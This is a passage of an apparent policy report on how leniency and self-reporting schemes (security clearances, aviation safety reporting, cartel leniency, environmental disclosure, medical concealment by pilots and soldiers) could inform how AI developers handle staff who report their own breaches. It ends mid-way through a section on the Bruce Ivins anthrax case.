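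The cut-off gives people a reason to report quickly, because they do not know when an investigator will find the record. It is also easier to apply than the gradual reduction in Kaplow and Shavell's model, since officials do not have to estimate how likely they were to discover the truth. People who miss the cut-off still have some reason to be honest, because a second lie would make their position worse.

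Contractors' employees can contest the refusal of a clearance at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). Officials must give their reasons in writing, and the employee can respond and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The government must prove any facts the employee disputes, and the employee must then persuade the judge to allow access despite them. Either side can appeal. The office publishes its decisions without the employees' names, so others can see how judges treated early and late admissions.

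### Drug admissions and false statements

Applicants who admit to drug use may worry about prosecution as well as their jobs. The government addresses part of this worry in Standard Form 86, its long-standing questionnaire for national security positions, by promising that prosecutors will not use truthful answers in the drug section, or information derived from them, as evidence against the applicant in a later criminal case. The promise covers, for example, an engineer's truthful admission that he bought cocaine two years ago.

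Despite the promise, an adjudicator can still refuse him a clearance over the cocaine. The promise does not protect him if he lies, and it does not prevent a prosecution based on evidence that the police obtained independently. It also does not cover the rest of the form, so an applicant who admits in another section to stealing from an employer gets no similar assurance.

Under the 2024 standards, people who update their answers through the official system receive the same protections against self-incrimination that the questionnaire describes. ODNI explains that this is because the update forms part of the questionnaire. Someone who makes the same admission informally to a supervisor may not have that protection.

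Wilfully lying about a material fact on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law also gives drug users a safer way to tell the truth.

### What mental-health denial figures leave out

DCSA's *Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024) tells applicants that adjudicators regard necessary mental health treatment as a positive step, though many people fear they will lose their clearance if they see a therapist. The document lists concerns much narrower than counselling in general, including court-ordered care, in-patient care and certain diagnoses that may impair judgement.

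The Defense Department's figures support this reassurance. Its adjudicators made about 5.4 million decisions between 2012 and 2020, and roughly 97,000 of the cases involved a psychological issue. They denied or revoked fewer than a hundred clearances on psychological grounds alone, which is at most about one in a thousand of those 97,000 cases.

This figure counts only refusals "on psychological grounds alone", so it excludes many difficult cases. If depression led someone to drink heavily and miss loan payments, and officials cited all three, the figure would not include the refusal. It would also leave out someone who kept her clearance after months of suspension, even if the suspension was what she had feared.

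The figures also leave out people who were too worried to apply for a clearance or to seek care. DCSA cites RAND research in which many service members did not regularly seek care for their symptoms, partly because they worried about how supervisors and colleagues would react. Suppose 1,000 engineers have depression, and fear of being denied a clearance keeps 600 from seeing a doctor and another 100 from applying. If officials approve the other 300, the denial rate is zero even though that fear affected 700 people. A developer's announcement that it had never penalised anyone for disclosing an illness would have the same problem, because perhaps only staff with mild illnesses had dared to disclose them.

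### What applicants get wrong

RAND's *Assessing Misperceptions Online About the Security Clearance Process* (covered by ClearanceJobs, 2023) examines what applicants believe about the process, drawing on public forums where people ask one another for advice. It also looks at the quality of official and private information. People who post on these forums are probably more worried than most applicants, so the posts show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are.

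*Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND, 2026) warns applicants that they must disclose marijuana use even where state law allows it, because federal law does not. It also says that officials keep no blacklist of countries, that debt and arrests do not automatically disqualify anyone, and that hiding drug use can do more damage than the use itself. Applicants who believe otherwise have a strong motive to conceal something that an adjudicator might have excused.

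Some mistaken beliefs about clearance rules were once correct. Before 2017, according to Walsh and colleagues, some departments required dual citizens to give up their foreign citizenship or surrender their foreign passports. An applicant who hides a second passport today may be relying on a relative's accurate account of the old rules. An AI developer that starts treating self-reports more leniently should likewise expect staff to believe for a while that the old practice still applies, and would have to tell them explicitly that it has ended.

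Applicants can also get bad advice from people they trust. Walsh and colleagues recommend that anyone who left something out because of bad advice contact their security officer at once, correct the answer, and note who gave the advice and when. Directive 4 allows credit for relying on bad advice only if it came from a lawyer or someone whose job included advising the applicant on security processes, and if the applicant cooperated fully once they learned the advice was wrong. Someone who followed an anonymous forum post would have to rely on having corrected the answer promptly.

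Official reassurance can also go too far. The RAND guide states that seeking mental-health treatment does not harm eligibility. That fairly describes ordinary counselling, but Directive 4 lists in-patient hospitalisation, even if voluntary, among the facts that may raise a concern. Readers who discover this may doubt the rest of the advice. Telling people that most treatment raises no problem, and then naming the exceptions, would be more accurate and perhaps more persuasive.

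RAND's *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, the project behind the 2026 guides, drew on stakeholder interviews, industry listening sessions and an examination of websites. These methods were well suited to finding out what confuses applicants, but they could not establish whether clearer information leads more people to disclose. The government office that oversees vetting reform paid for the work. This gave RAND's team good access to officials, but it may also have made the guides more reassuring than an independent adviser's would be.

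### What an AI developer could copy

Published criteria would be the easiest part of the clearance system for an AI developer to adopt. A developer could list the facts that count for and against someone who reports a debt, an approach by an outsider or a lost device, with worked examples. It could promise credit to anyone who corrects a false answer before being confronted, and define "prompt" with a short deadline. It could also have one person hear a report and another decide what to do about it.

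Conditional access would also be useful. A company that can only dismiss or forgive has no good response to a serious but repairable problem. With conditions, it could let the gambling engineer keep working on training code while he sees a debt adviser and shows every three months that he is repaying what he owes. These conditions would burden him much less than losing the work would.

Other parts would transfer badly to AI developers. The law limits what a company can ask about arrests and health, and a company would be unwise to resolve every doubt against the employee, as clearance officials do. The government can defend that rule because a mistake may endanger national security and nobody has a right to a clearance. If a company applied it to a researcher who had only disclosed a foreign relative, her colleagues would learn not to make disclosures of their own.

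Developers also lack the government's legal authority and access to intelligence files. They would have few cases to learn from, while government adjudicators are trained and see cases steadily. At a company with five serious self-reports a year, the outcome may depend on whether the manager needs the engineer who reported for the next training run. A small permanent panel from outside the employee's team would be more consistent, though it would still need training. In so small a group, people might be identifiable even if the panel published its decisions without names, so the company could instead publish invented cases based on the real ones.

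Another gap is that most private employees in the United States work at will and have no general right to contest a dismissal. The company could partly fill it by offering an internal appeal, with written reasons, a chance to reply, and a final decision by someone who had no part in the first. The government does not always offer this much. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals* reports that in January 2026 the Air Force stopped holding hearings, in person or online, for people who lose access to its most tightly restricted programmes. A security director or deputy now decides these appeals from documents. Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told the newspaper that employees sometimes have to guess why they lost access. A company could withdraw a promised hearing just as easily, so staff would have more reason to rely on the promise if it were written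 into their employment contracts.

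## What leniency schemes have achieved

Clearance officials give credit for self-reports, but their decisions don't show whether the credit persuaded anyone to come forward. Aviation, competition law and environmental regulation have offered leniency long enough for researchers to look for an effect. Leniency seems to prompt self-reports, especially from those who already fear discovery, and there is little sign that it encourages wrongdoing. However, the aviation schemes mostly protect people who made honest errors, and the other two fields deal mainly with companies.

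### How pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, has invited pilots and other aviation workers to report safety problems, including their own errors, since 1975. Reports first went to the FAA itself, which could suspend the licence of anyone who confessed. Within months, the FAA decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which has no power over licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

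The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also removes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

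The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The strip is useful if the FAA hears of the same event from someone else. Suppose a controller reports a pilot for straying into restricted airspace. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must have had no other violation found against her in the previous five years.

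A federal appeals court has read "inadvertent and not deliberate" as also excluding reckless conduct, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential either. NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so it says people should not use the system to report, for example, drug running.

### How airlines handle reports from their own staff

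An AI developer could more easily imitate the second scheme, in which employees report to a committee that includes their employer. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the rules for airlines and other companies that choose to take part. A manager, a representative of the workforce and an FAA inspector review each report together and try to reach a decision all three can accept. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides whether to accept the report.

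If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the company may not use the report to discipline him. The committee can require training or counselling, which stays out of his personnel file. If he doesn't complete it, he loses the protection.

| | Reports to NASA | Reports to an airline committee |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | No fine or licence suspension | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report |
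| Deadline | Ten days | Set case by case; none if nobody else has revealed the event |
| Excluded conduct | Deliberate or reckless violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence | Deliberate or reckless violations, crimes, drug and alcohol cases, falsification, conduct outside work |
| Earlier violations | No waiver if the FAA found one in the past five years | The committee may exclude a repeat of the same fault |

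The company can still discipline an employee using evidence it obtained independently, but it cannot punish him for what only he revealed, however late he reported it. This fits the economists' argument that credit should be greatest when discovery is least likely. A strict deadline would discourage reports that the company has no other way of getting.

An employee takes some risk by reporting, because he may misjudge whether his conduct qualifies for leniency. If the committee excludes a report because it involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA and the company may both use all of it against him. If the committee finds only that he was reckless, the FAA may use basic facts such as the date and flight number to start its own investigation, but not the rest of the report.

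If the committee discovers that a colleague was also involved, it can invite him to submit a report and receive the same protection. If he declines, it refers his possible violation to the FAA. An AI developer could use this rule when an engineer admits to a breach that she and her manager committed together. The manager would have a fair chance to come forward, but would know the company was already aware of the breach.

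Neither scheme would clearly protect the researcher who lost a laptop with unreleased code on it. If she knew that copying the code was forbidden, an airline committee would have to exclude her report. A developer that wants prompt reports from people like her would need to cover some minor deliberate breaches too. The engineer who sold a training method to a stranger would fall well outside both schemes. Aviation is a good model for handling mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether thieves would confess.

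### What the number of reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023 (106,087 over the year), according to a NASA programme briefing. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, and the system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, gives a total so far of over 2.3 million. When the FAA moved to narrow the original protection in 1979, opponents in the industry warned that safety would suffer. The narrower protection did not stop people from reporting, at least in the long run.

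These figures show that many people are willing to use the system, but not how many would have reported without the waiver, because everyone in US aviation is offered it and so there is no comparison group. Air traffic has also grown, and electronic filing has made reporting easier. Companies can now send NASA copies of reports that staff made internally, so some of the growth in reports may come from employees who never decided to write to NASA.

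The reports are also poor evidence of how often errors happen. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that the agency does not verify them, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent enter the database. The database therefore contains only a selection of what people chose to report.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a shared programme for smaller operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Recorded violations fell from six to none over the same months. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the earlier figures, or fewer people may have taken part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation could be the more likely explanation, since NASA was still receiving about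 11,000 reports a month.

The US Air Force saw a similar fall in reports from its transport and refuelling crews. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) gives 688 reports for the 2024 fiscal year and 483 for 2025 with one month left, on course for about 543 over the full year. The count alone doesn't show whether crews reported a smaller share of their errors or made fewer errors. If they made, say, 1,000 reportable errors in each year, the share they reported fell from 69 to 54 per cent. If they reported the same share in both years, they made about a fifth fewer errors in 2025.

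An AI developer would learn more by comparing self-reports with something it can measure independently. If an inventory check finds 20 laptops missing and staff had already reported 15 of them, the reporting rate is 75%. The company could compare this rate before and after it introduced mitigation credit. It could not do so for secrets that staff let slip in conversation, because it has no independent record of those leaks.

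### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market instead of competing. Since 1978, the United States has offered leniency to cartel members that confess, and it greatly expanded the offer in 1993. The European Union followed in 1996. In the US, only the first firm to confess can escape prosecution, while in the EU later ones can also get smaller reductions in their fines. In 2000, a senior US official called the American programme the greatest investigative tool available against cartels (quoted in *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, a research review by Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023).

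Researchers trying to test such claims face the same problem as in aviation. Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that researchers can observe only the cartels that authorities discover. If discoveries rise, leniency may have exposed more cartels, or more cartels may have formed.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked at how cartel discoveries changed over time. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller tested this prediction against every US cartel indictment and similar charging document over 20 years, and the results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. But another change at about the same time could have produced a similar pattern.

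The first European programme seems to have done less. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a study by Brenner of 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After 1996, investigations were about a year and a half shorter, but Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected. A later study found that more firms reported themselves after the EU clarified in 2002 which firms would qualify for full immunity. None of this research had a good control group, because every member state got the new rules at once, but it suggests that people may not respond to a promise until they can tell whether it covers them.

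A confession may come too late to prevent much harm. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, studied European decisions over 16 years and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. An AI developer that counts old confessions as successes could similarly overestimate how much harm its scheme prevents. An engineer who admits to a leak three years later may help the company understand what happened, but the company can no longer stop it.

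### A laboratory test of leniency

In the laboratory, researchers can see every cartel, including those that the authorities would have missed. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; published in a journal in 2012) reports an experiment in which 390 paid participants in Stockholm and Rome played competing firms. They played in anonymous pairs and chose prices in each round. Each player earned 100 points if both chose the competitive price, and 180 if both charged the most profitable joint price. But a player who undercut the joint price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

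Before setting prices, the two players could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. In one version this was legal. In the others, an undiscovered cartel had a 10 per cent chance of being detected in each round, and each player in a detected cartel was fined 200 points. Players could also report the cartel themselves. In the "fines only" version, reporting did not reduce their fine. In the leniency version, a player who was the only one to report paid nothing, and in the reward version that player also received the partner's fine. If both players reported in either of these last two versions, each paid half the fine.

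| Version | Rounds in which a pair had a cartel | Cartels reported by a member, per round | Average price (0 to 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 96.1% | Not possible | 4.92 |
| Fines only | 58.3% | 9.2% | 5.35 |
| Leniency | 26.4% | 50.7% | 4.85 |
| Rewards | 23.0% | 93.7% | 3.97 |

Leniency increased reporting and reduced wrongdoing. Players were in cartels less than half as often as under fines alone, and convicted pairs were slower to form another cartel. This is the clearest evidence against the fear that offering leniency encourages rule-breaking, although the participants risked small sums, not their careers.

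The cartels that did form under leniency were durable and charged high prices, so the average price was about the same as when cartels were legal. Bigoni and colleagues think players who had agreed on a price were afraid to cheat, because cheating and reporting destroyed trust and led to a long price war. If something similar happens among employees, the number of breaches could fall while the most determined offenders carry on.

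Rewards cut prices further, apparently because many players proposed a cartel to trap their partner, then undercut the agreed price and collected the fine. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. A company that paid bonuses for confessions could likewise give staff a reason to create something to confess. Lighter treatment is safer because it leaves the employee no better off than if he had obeyed the rule.

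Players also confessed out of self-interest rather than remorse. Under leniency, about 70 per cent of those who undercut their partner reported the cartel before the partner could find out, which let them keep the profit from cheating and avoid the fine. A later experiment, reported in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), found that distrust was the main reason leniency deterred cartels. With a high fine, leniency worked well even when the authority had no chance of finding a cartel by itself, because players feared that their partner would report it.

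These results apply best to breaches that involve several colleagues. An employee who steals alone has no partner who might report him first, and if he works for a foreign intelligence service, his handler has no reason to confess to the company. At Google, an intern used Linwei Ding's badge to make it look like Ding was in the office. If the first person to come forward had been promised the most credit, Ding would have had to worry that the intern would report him. Even then, colleagues who know each other well may be less likely to report each other than strangers in a laboratory. Hinloopen and colleagues report that leniency works less well in experiments that let participants talk freely.

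The European record also gives some reason to limit repeated leniency. FREE Policy Briefs reports that 89 of the 510 cartel members the Commission fined from 1998 to 2014 had been fined for collusion more than once. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, repeat offenders received larger reductions, perhaps because they had learned how to use the system. This doesn't show that leniency caused their later offences, but an employer could follow the FAA and give full credit only to people without a recent violation, while still taking a second report into account.

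Penalties that the authority doesn't control can make leniency less appealing. Applications in Europe have fallen considerably in recent years, and one suggested reason is a 2014 law that made it easier for a cartel's customers to claim compensation. A firm that escapes the fine may now pay more in damages. The threat of prosecution can weaken an employer's promise of leniency in the same way.

### Environmental violations and the pressure to disclose

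Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered smaller fines to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A company that meets all the conditions can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still recover what the company saved by breaking the law.

In a 2008 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use this offer to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and pressure therefore seem to work together. But part of the link with enforcement may exist because inspectors tend to visit facilities with more violations, which have more to disclose.

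In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found better compliance among facilities that promised to police themselves. This is reassuring, though managers who volunteer a violation may already have decided to improve. In related work published in 2010, they found that facilities with a poor record were less likely to keep that promise. Facilities were more likely to keep it if they were under close surveillance and had not been explicitly threatened with punishment when they made it.

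However, a company can ask its lawyers what a disclosure will cost, pay the fine and continue operating, while an employee often decides alone and may lose his income and reputation. The environmental findings support offering leniency alongside a real chance of discovery, but they probably overstate how readily individuals will respond to it.

### When people confess to only part of what they did

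Companies that reward any admission may get many that are incomplete. In 2014 Eyal Peer, Alessandro Acquisti and Shaul Shalvi published experiments in which people predicted coin tosses and were paid for each correct prediction they claimed. Nobody checked the claims, so participants could lie. The researchers later gave some of them a chance to confess.

Many of those who confessed admitted to only some of their cheating, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. They correctly expected a partial confession to be more believable than none, but it made them feel worse than either a full confession or silence. People's accounts of confessions in everyday life showed the same pattern.

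An engineer who described three training methods to a stranger might therefore admit to describing only one. His colleagues would probably believe him, because he had volunteered something embarrassing, and might stop looking for more. If he had said nothing, they would have had no false account to rely on. The experiments involved small sums and trivial lies, so they cannot show how common this would be at an AI developer, but the temptation to confess only in part is presumably stronger when a job is at stake.

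A company can reduce the problem by giving credit only for a full account and withdrawing it if the employee turns out to have held something back. An airline committee can likewise reopen a closed report when new evidence shows that it should have been excluded. But an employee who has told half the truth will say nothing more if telling the rest would lose him all credit. Since 2006 the EU has let firms improve their case after an initial declaration. A developer could let an employee secure his credit with a brief first report, then give him a week and access to a lawyer to complete it.

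### A way out for spies

David Charney, a psychiatrist, has proposed offering leniency to spies, the people least likely to accept it. He interviewed several imprisoned spies, including Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for about two decades. Charney came to believe that many spies act out of an unbearable sense of personal failure and later regret it, but see no safe way to stop. In a 2014 paper he proposed a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, separate from the agencies where spies work. A spy could turn himself in there, explain everything he had done, and receive a much lighter punishment than a court would normally impose.

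The best argument for the idea is that a remorseful spy now has little reason to stop. If he confesses, he may spend decades in prison, and if he ends contact, his handlers can threaten to expose him. An early confession could prevent years of further damage and reveal what the other side had learned, so a government might gain far more from it than from a longer sentence. Hanssen's history suggests that there are times when a spy might be willing to confess. After his wife caught him with suspicious papers in about 1980, he confessed to a priest, who reportedly advised him to give the money to charity. He stopped for several years, then began again in 1985.

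It is less clear that he would have gone to a government office. Charney's evidence comes from a few spies who had already been caught and had reason to say they had wanted to stop. A known route to leniency might also tempt someone to start spying, assuming he could confess later. Limiting the offer to people not yet under suspicion would reduce this risk, since nobody can be sure of confessing in time. This limit would not satisfy those who think it unjust to spare a spy whose information got people killed.

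A committed spy could also use the office to mislead investigators. In January 1963 Nicholas Elliott, a British intelligence officer, confronted his former colleague Kim Philby in Beirut and offered him immunity in return for a full confession. Philby admitted that he had worked for the Soviet Union but falsely claimed to have stopped in the 1940s. Later that month he fled to Moscow. Philby had not come forward on his own initiative, so the case is a poor test of Charney's proposal, but it shows how a partial confession can delay action against a spy.

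The US government has announced no such office and appears to have published no formal assessment of the idea. An AI developer could not create one alone, because it cannot bind prosecutors. But it could pay for independent lawyers and ask the government to name an official the lawyers could approach without identifying their client. An employee who had begun to pass secrets to a foreign intelligence service could then find out what terms he might get before giving his name.

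## What people hide when a job is at stake

Officials who run leniency schemes cannot count the people who keep quiet. Researchers have learned more about them by asking pilots and soldiers, in confidence, what they withhold when an honest answer could end their careers. About a quarter of the American pilots in one large survey admitted to withholding or misrepresenting health information. In another study, soldiers reported mental-health problems two to four times as often when they answered anonymously. AI developers can seldom ask about health, so these figures do not predict what their staff would hide. But their staff would also be confiding in an organisation that can stop them from working.

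### Pilots who avoid doctors

Most American pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and the FAA can withhold it because of a diagnosis or medication. Between November 2019 and August 2021, William Hoffman, then training as a neurologist, and six other physicians ran an internet survey on how pilots respond to the risk of losing certification. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, a later comparison with Canada, reports that 4,320 American pilots consented to the survey and that the researchers used answers from 3,765 of them.

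*Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, reports that 2,111 pilots (56.1 per cent of those surveyed) had at some time avoided health care, mainly because they feared losing their certificate. This figure covers several kinds of behaviour, including flying with a symptom that a doctor should have checked. Fewer pilots, 994 (26.8 per cent), said they had sometimes withheld or misrepresented information when they sought care, which is the result closest to a failure to self-report. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* reports that seven per cent had not disclosed a prescription medicine.

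Hoffman's team recruited pilots through social media advertisements and US Air Force clinics, so the sample may not represent all American pilots. Pilots with a grievance against the FAA may have been more eager to answer, and those with the most to hide may not have trusted the survey. The results also don't show how serious the omissions were, because a pilot who left out a bad week of sleep counts the same as one who left out a heart condition.

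Military pilots were more secretive. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* found that, of the 264 pilots in its sample, 72 per cent had avoided care and 42.5 per cent had withheld information at a medical screening. Their doctors work for the same organisation that decides whether they fly, much as a company's security team works for the employer.

In the survey *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 28.3 per cent of 1,220 airline pilots did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms, for fear of losing their certificate, but 54 per cent said they would report symptoms if a procedure ensured that this would not affect their career. Many of those pilots may have had no symptoms to report, and no regulator could honestly guarantee this to everyone. The answers still suggest that job security matters a great deal, though probably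 not to every pilot who stays silent. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of the research, also attributes pilots' silence to a professional culture of self-reliance.

*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that health problems pilots had not reported played a part in at least 5 per cent of fatal accidents in US general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015. Many countries require doctors to notify the authorities about unfit pilots. This catches some pilots who would never report themselves, but it gives those who know of the rule another reason to avoid seeing a doctor.

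### Soldiers who answered by name and anonymously

In a study published in 2011, Christopher Warner and colleagues came closer to measuring how much people hide. In 2008, 3,502 soldiers from one US infantry brigade completed the Army's routine post-deployment health screening, which recorded their names. Warner's team invited 2,500 of them to answer the same mental-health questions anonymously at the same time, and 1,712 did.

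Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal thoughts and an interest in getting care two to four times as often on the anonymous form as on the named one. Differences in who chose to take part could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if none of the 788 soldiers who declined had any symptoms, a threefold gap would shrink only to about twofold.

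Among the soldiers whose anonymous answers pointed to depression or PTSD, 20.3 per cent said they were uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly. That is surprisingly few, because a twofold gap between anonymous and named answers would mean that about half of those with symptoms left them off the named form. Apparently, many who hid symptoms did not say they were uncomfortable answering honestly. Hoffman's survey also relied on pilots to admit concealment, so it may understate how much they conceal.

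A British study found a smaller difference. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately to UK troops in Iraq. The 315 people who answered anonymously reported more PTSD than the 296 who gave contact details, but common disorders such as anxiety and depression showed no clear difference. Alternating the forms made the two groups more comparable than in the American study. The stakes may also have been lower, because the troops were answering researchers' questions rather than undergoing an official screening.

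People may even conceal things that their employer could look up. *Low validity of self report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (2012) compared the mandatory health forms of 15,195 US service members sent to Afghanistan with their military medical records, and found the forms a poor guide to who had a recent mental health diagnosis. Some service members may have forgotten or misread the question. Besides offering better reassurance, the military could have checked the records.

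### Easier medical rules for pilots

Pilots who disclose a mental-health problem usually fly again. *Grote doorbraak voor mentale gezondheid van piloten* (2026), from the Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky, reports, citing an FAA committee, that the agency at first refuses about 20 per cent of the pilots and air traffic controllers who report a diagnosis but finally refuses only about 0.1 per cent. Like the denial figures for security clearances, these cover only people who came forward. They also leave out the wait, which is itself a penalty for disclosing. Psychiatric review alone takes 150 to 180 days, and ALPA says that a pilot may need more than a year to get permission to fly on antidepressants.

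The FAA has begun to shorten the waits for medical clearance that pilots with mental health conditions face. Since July 2026, medical examiners have been able to renew certificates for some pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions, according to *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (Ryan, 2026). In November the agency decided to let pilots it has already approved fly again 30 days after a dose change if they are stable. It also cut the wait after stopping antidepressants from 90 to 60 days. The agency has increased its number of medical officers from 52 to 78, according to AVweb's *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*.

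Most of these changes help pilots already in the system. The July rule and the rule on doses apply only after the FAA has approved a pilot once. A pilot who has told nobody still faces the long first review, which is when staying silent is most tempting. A bill that the Senate passed in September 2026 would go further. AVweb's *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* reports that the bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical regulations and authorise up to $15 million a year to train examiners and reduce the backlog. The House of Representatives passed its own version in 2025 but would have to approve the Senate's.

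No one seems to have published a measurement yet of whether the reforms have made pilots more candid. A rise in reported diagnoses would be hard to interpret, since it could also mean that more pilots were ill or seeing a doctor. Repeating Hoffman's survey with the same questions and a better sample would be more informative.

Pilots who admit to alcohol or drug dependence can return to flying under a monitoring programme dating from the 1970s. The FAA says thousands have done so and claims a success rate of 85 per cent. But in August 2026 a pilots' group petitioned for fixed monitoring periods, objective criteria for reducing monitoring, and independent review of disputed decisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review*. The Transportation Department's inspector general is auditing the programme. A pilot deciding whether to admit to a drinking problem will want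 to know when the monitoring would end, as would the gambling engineer if his employer let him keep his access on conditions.

### What changes an answer

Survey researchers have faced the same problem for decades with questions about drugs, sex and money. In a 2007 review, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded that much of the misreporting is deliberate, with people editing the true answer before they give it. They cite studies that checked answers against urine tests, in which 30 to 70 per cent of those who tested positive for cocaine or opiates denied recent use.

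People admit to more when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions, probably because they don't have to watch anyone react. A form reduces embarrassment, but it does much less to reduce the fear of what the organisation will do, since the employer still reads the answers. An engineer might find it easier to type "I owe $60,000" than to say it to a security officer, but he may hide the debt if he expects to lose his access either way.

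Wording also affects what people disclose, though less predictably. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to introduce a question with a forgiving remark, such as that many people fall behind on their bills. Plain terms and a definite time period are a safer choice because they make it harder for an honest person to misunderstand the question or for a reluctant one to decide that it does not apply.

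In 1995, Eleanor Singer and two colleagues reviewed experiments on promises of confidentiality and found that they improved responses to sensitive questions but made little difference otherwise. But in earlier experiments, Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz had found that elaborate assurances led people to expect more threatening questions and made them less willing to take part. A long legal notice above a question about holiday travel could have the same effect on an engineer, who may start to wonder what the company suspects.

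Most of this research involved strangers who could not dismiss the people they questioned. Its findings on embarrassment and wording probably apply fairly well at an AI developer. However, a survey organisation can keep its promise of confidentiality by publishing only totals, while a security team may have to act on what an individual tells it.

### Nuclear reliability programmes

The US armed forces certify the people who work with nuclear weapons under Personnel Reliability Programs. Certified staff must report changes in their lives that could affect their fitness for the work, and supervisors, medical staff and colleagues also watch for such changes. Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF Improves Its Personnel Reliability Program* gives the example of a pending divorce, which an airman in the programme must report to his commander, though an airman in an ordinary job might not need to.

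A commander can take someone off nuclear duties for as long as a problem lasts without treating it as misconduct. For example, an airman who is prescribed strong painkillers after dental surgery might report them, do other work for a week and then go back. If people often step aside for routine reasons like this, someone who does so because of a divorce or depression attracts less attention. If an AI developer restricted access only in alarming cases, everybody would know that a restricted colleague was in trouble.

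Reviewers have complained mainly about the paperwork. In April 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Air Force programme as "mired in bureaucratic excesses", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. The programme covered 12,000 people in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at bases, or about three hours per person. At that rate, a developer with 500 people in sensitive roles would need about 1,600 hours a year, less than one full-time job. The Air Force responded by rewriting the manual. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* says the new version removed requirements that individual bases had added and clarified the standards for judging fitness.

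Certification has not always identified dangerous people. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, calls the programmes "imperfect solutions" and describes a 1991 paper by Herbert Abrams on the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 of the 5,000 service members were certified. Within a year, certified people committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. Abrams picked these cases to illustrate failure, and Schouten does not say whether any of the four had hidden something that a better form would have revealed. Schouten, a psychiatrist, argues that screening works only if screeners can see the relevant records, including medical ones, and know how to interpret them. The military can give them that access, but a private employer generally cannot.

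### Bruce Ivins and the unread answers

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, apparently after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no court tried the case.

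There are reasons to doubt his guilt. The Associated Press (2011) reported that a scientific committee found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated". According to PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax*, controls on anthrax stocks were so loose that more people may have had access than investigators assumed.

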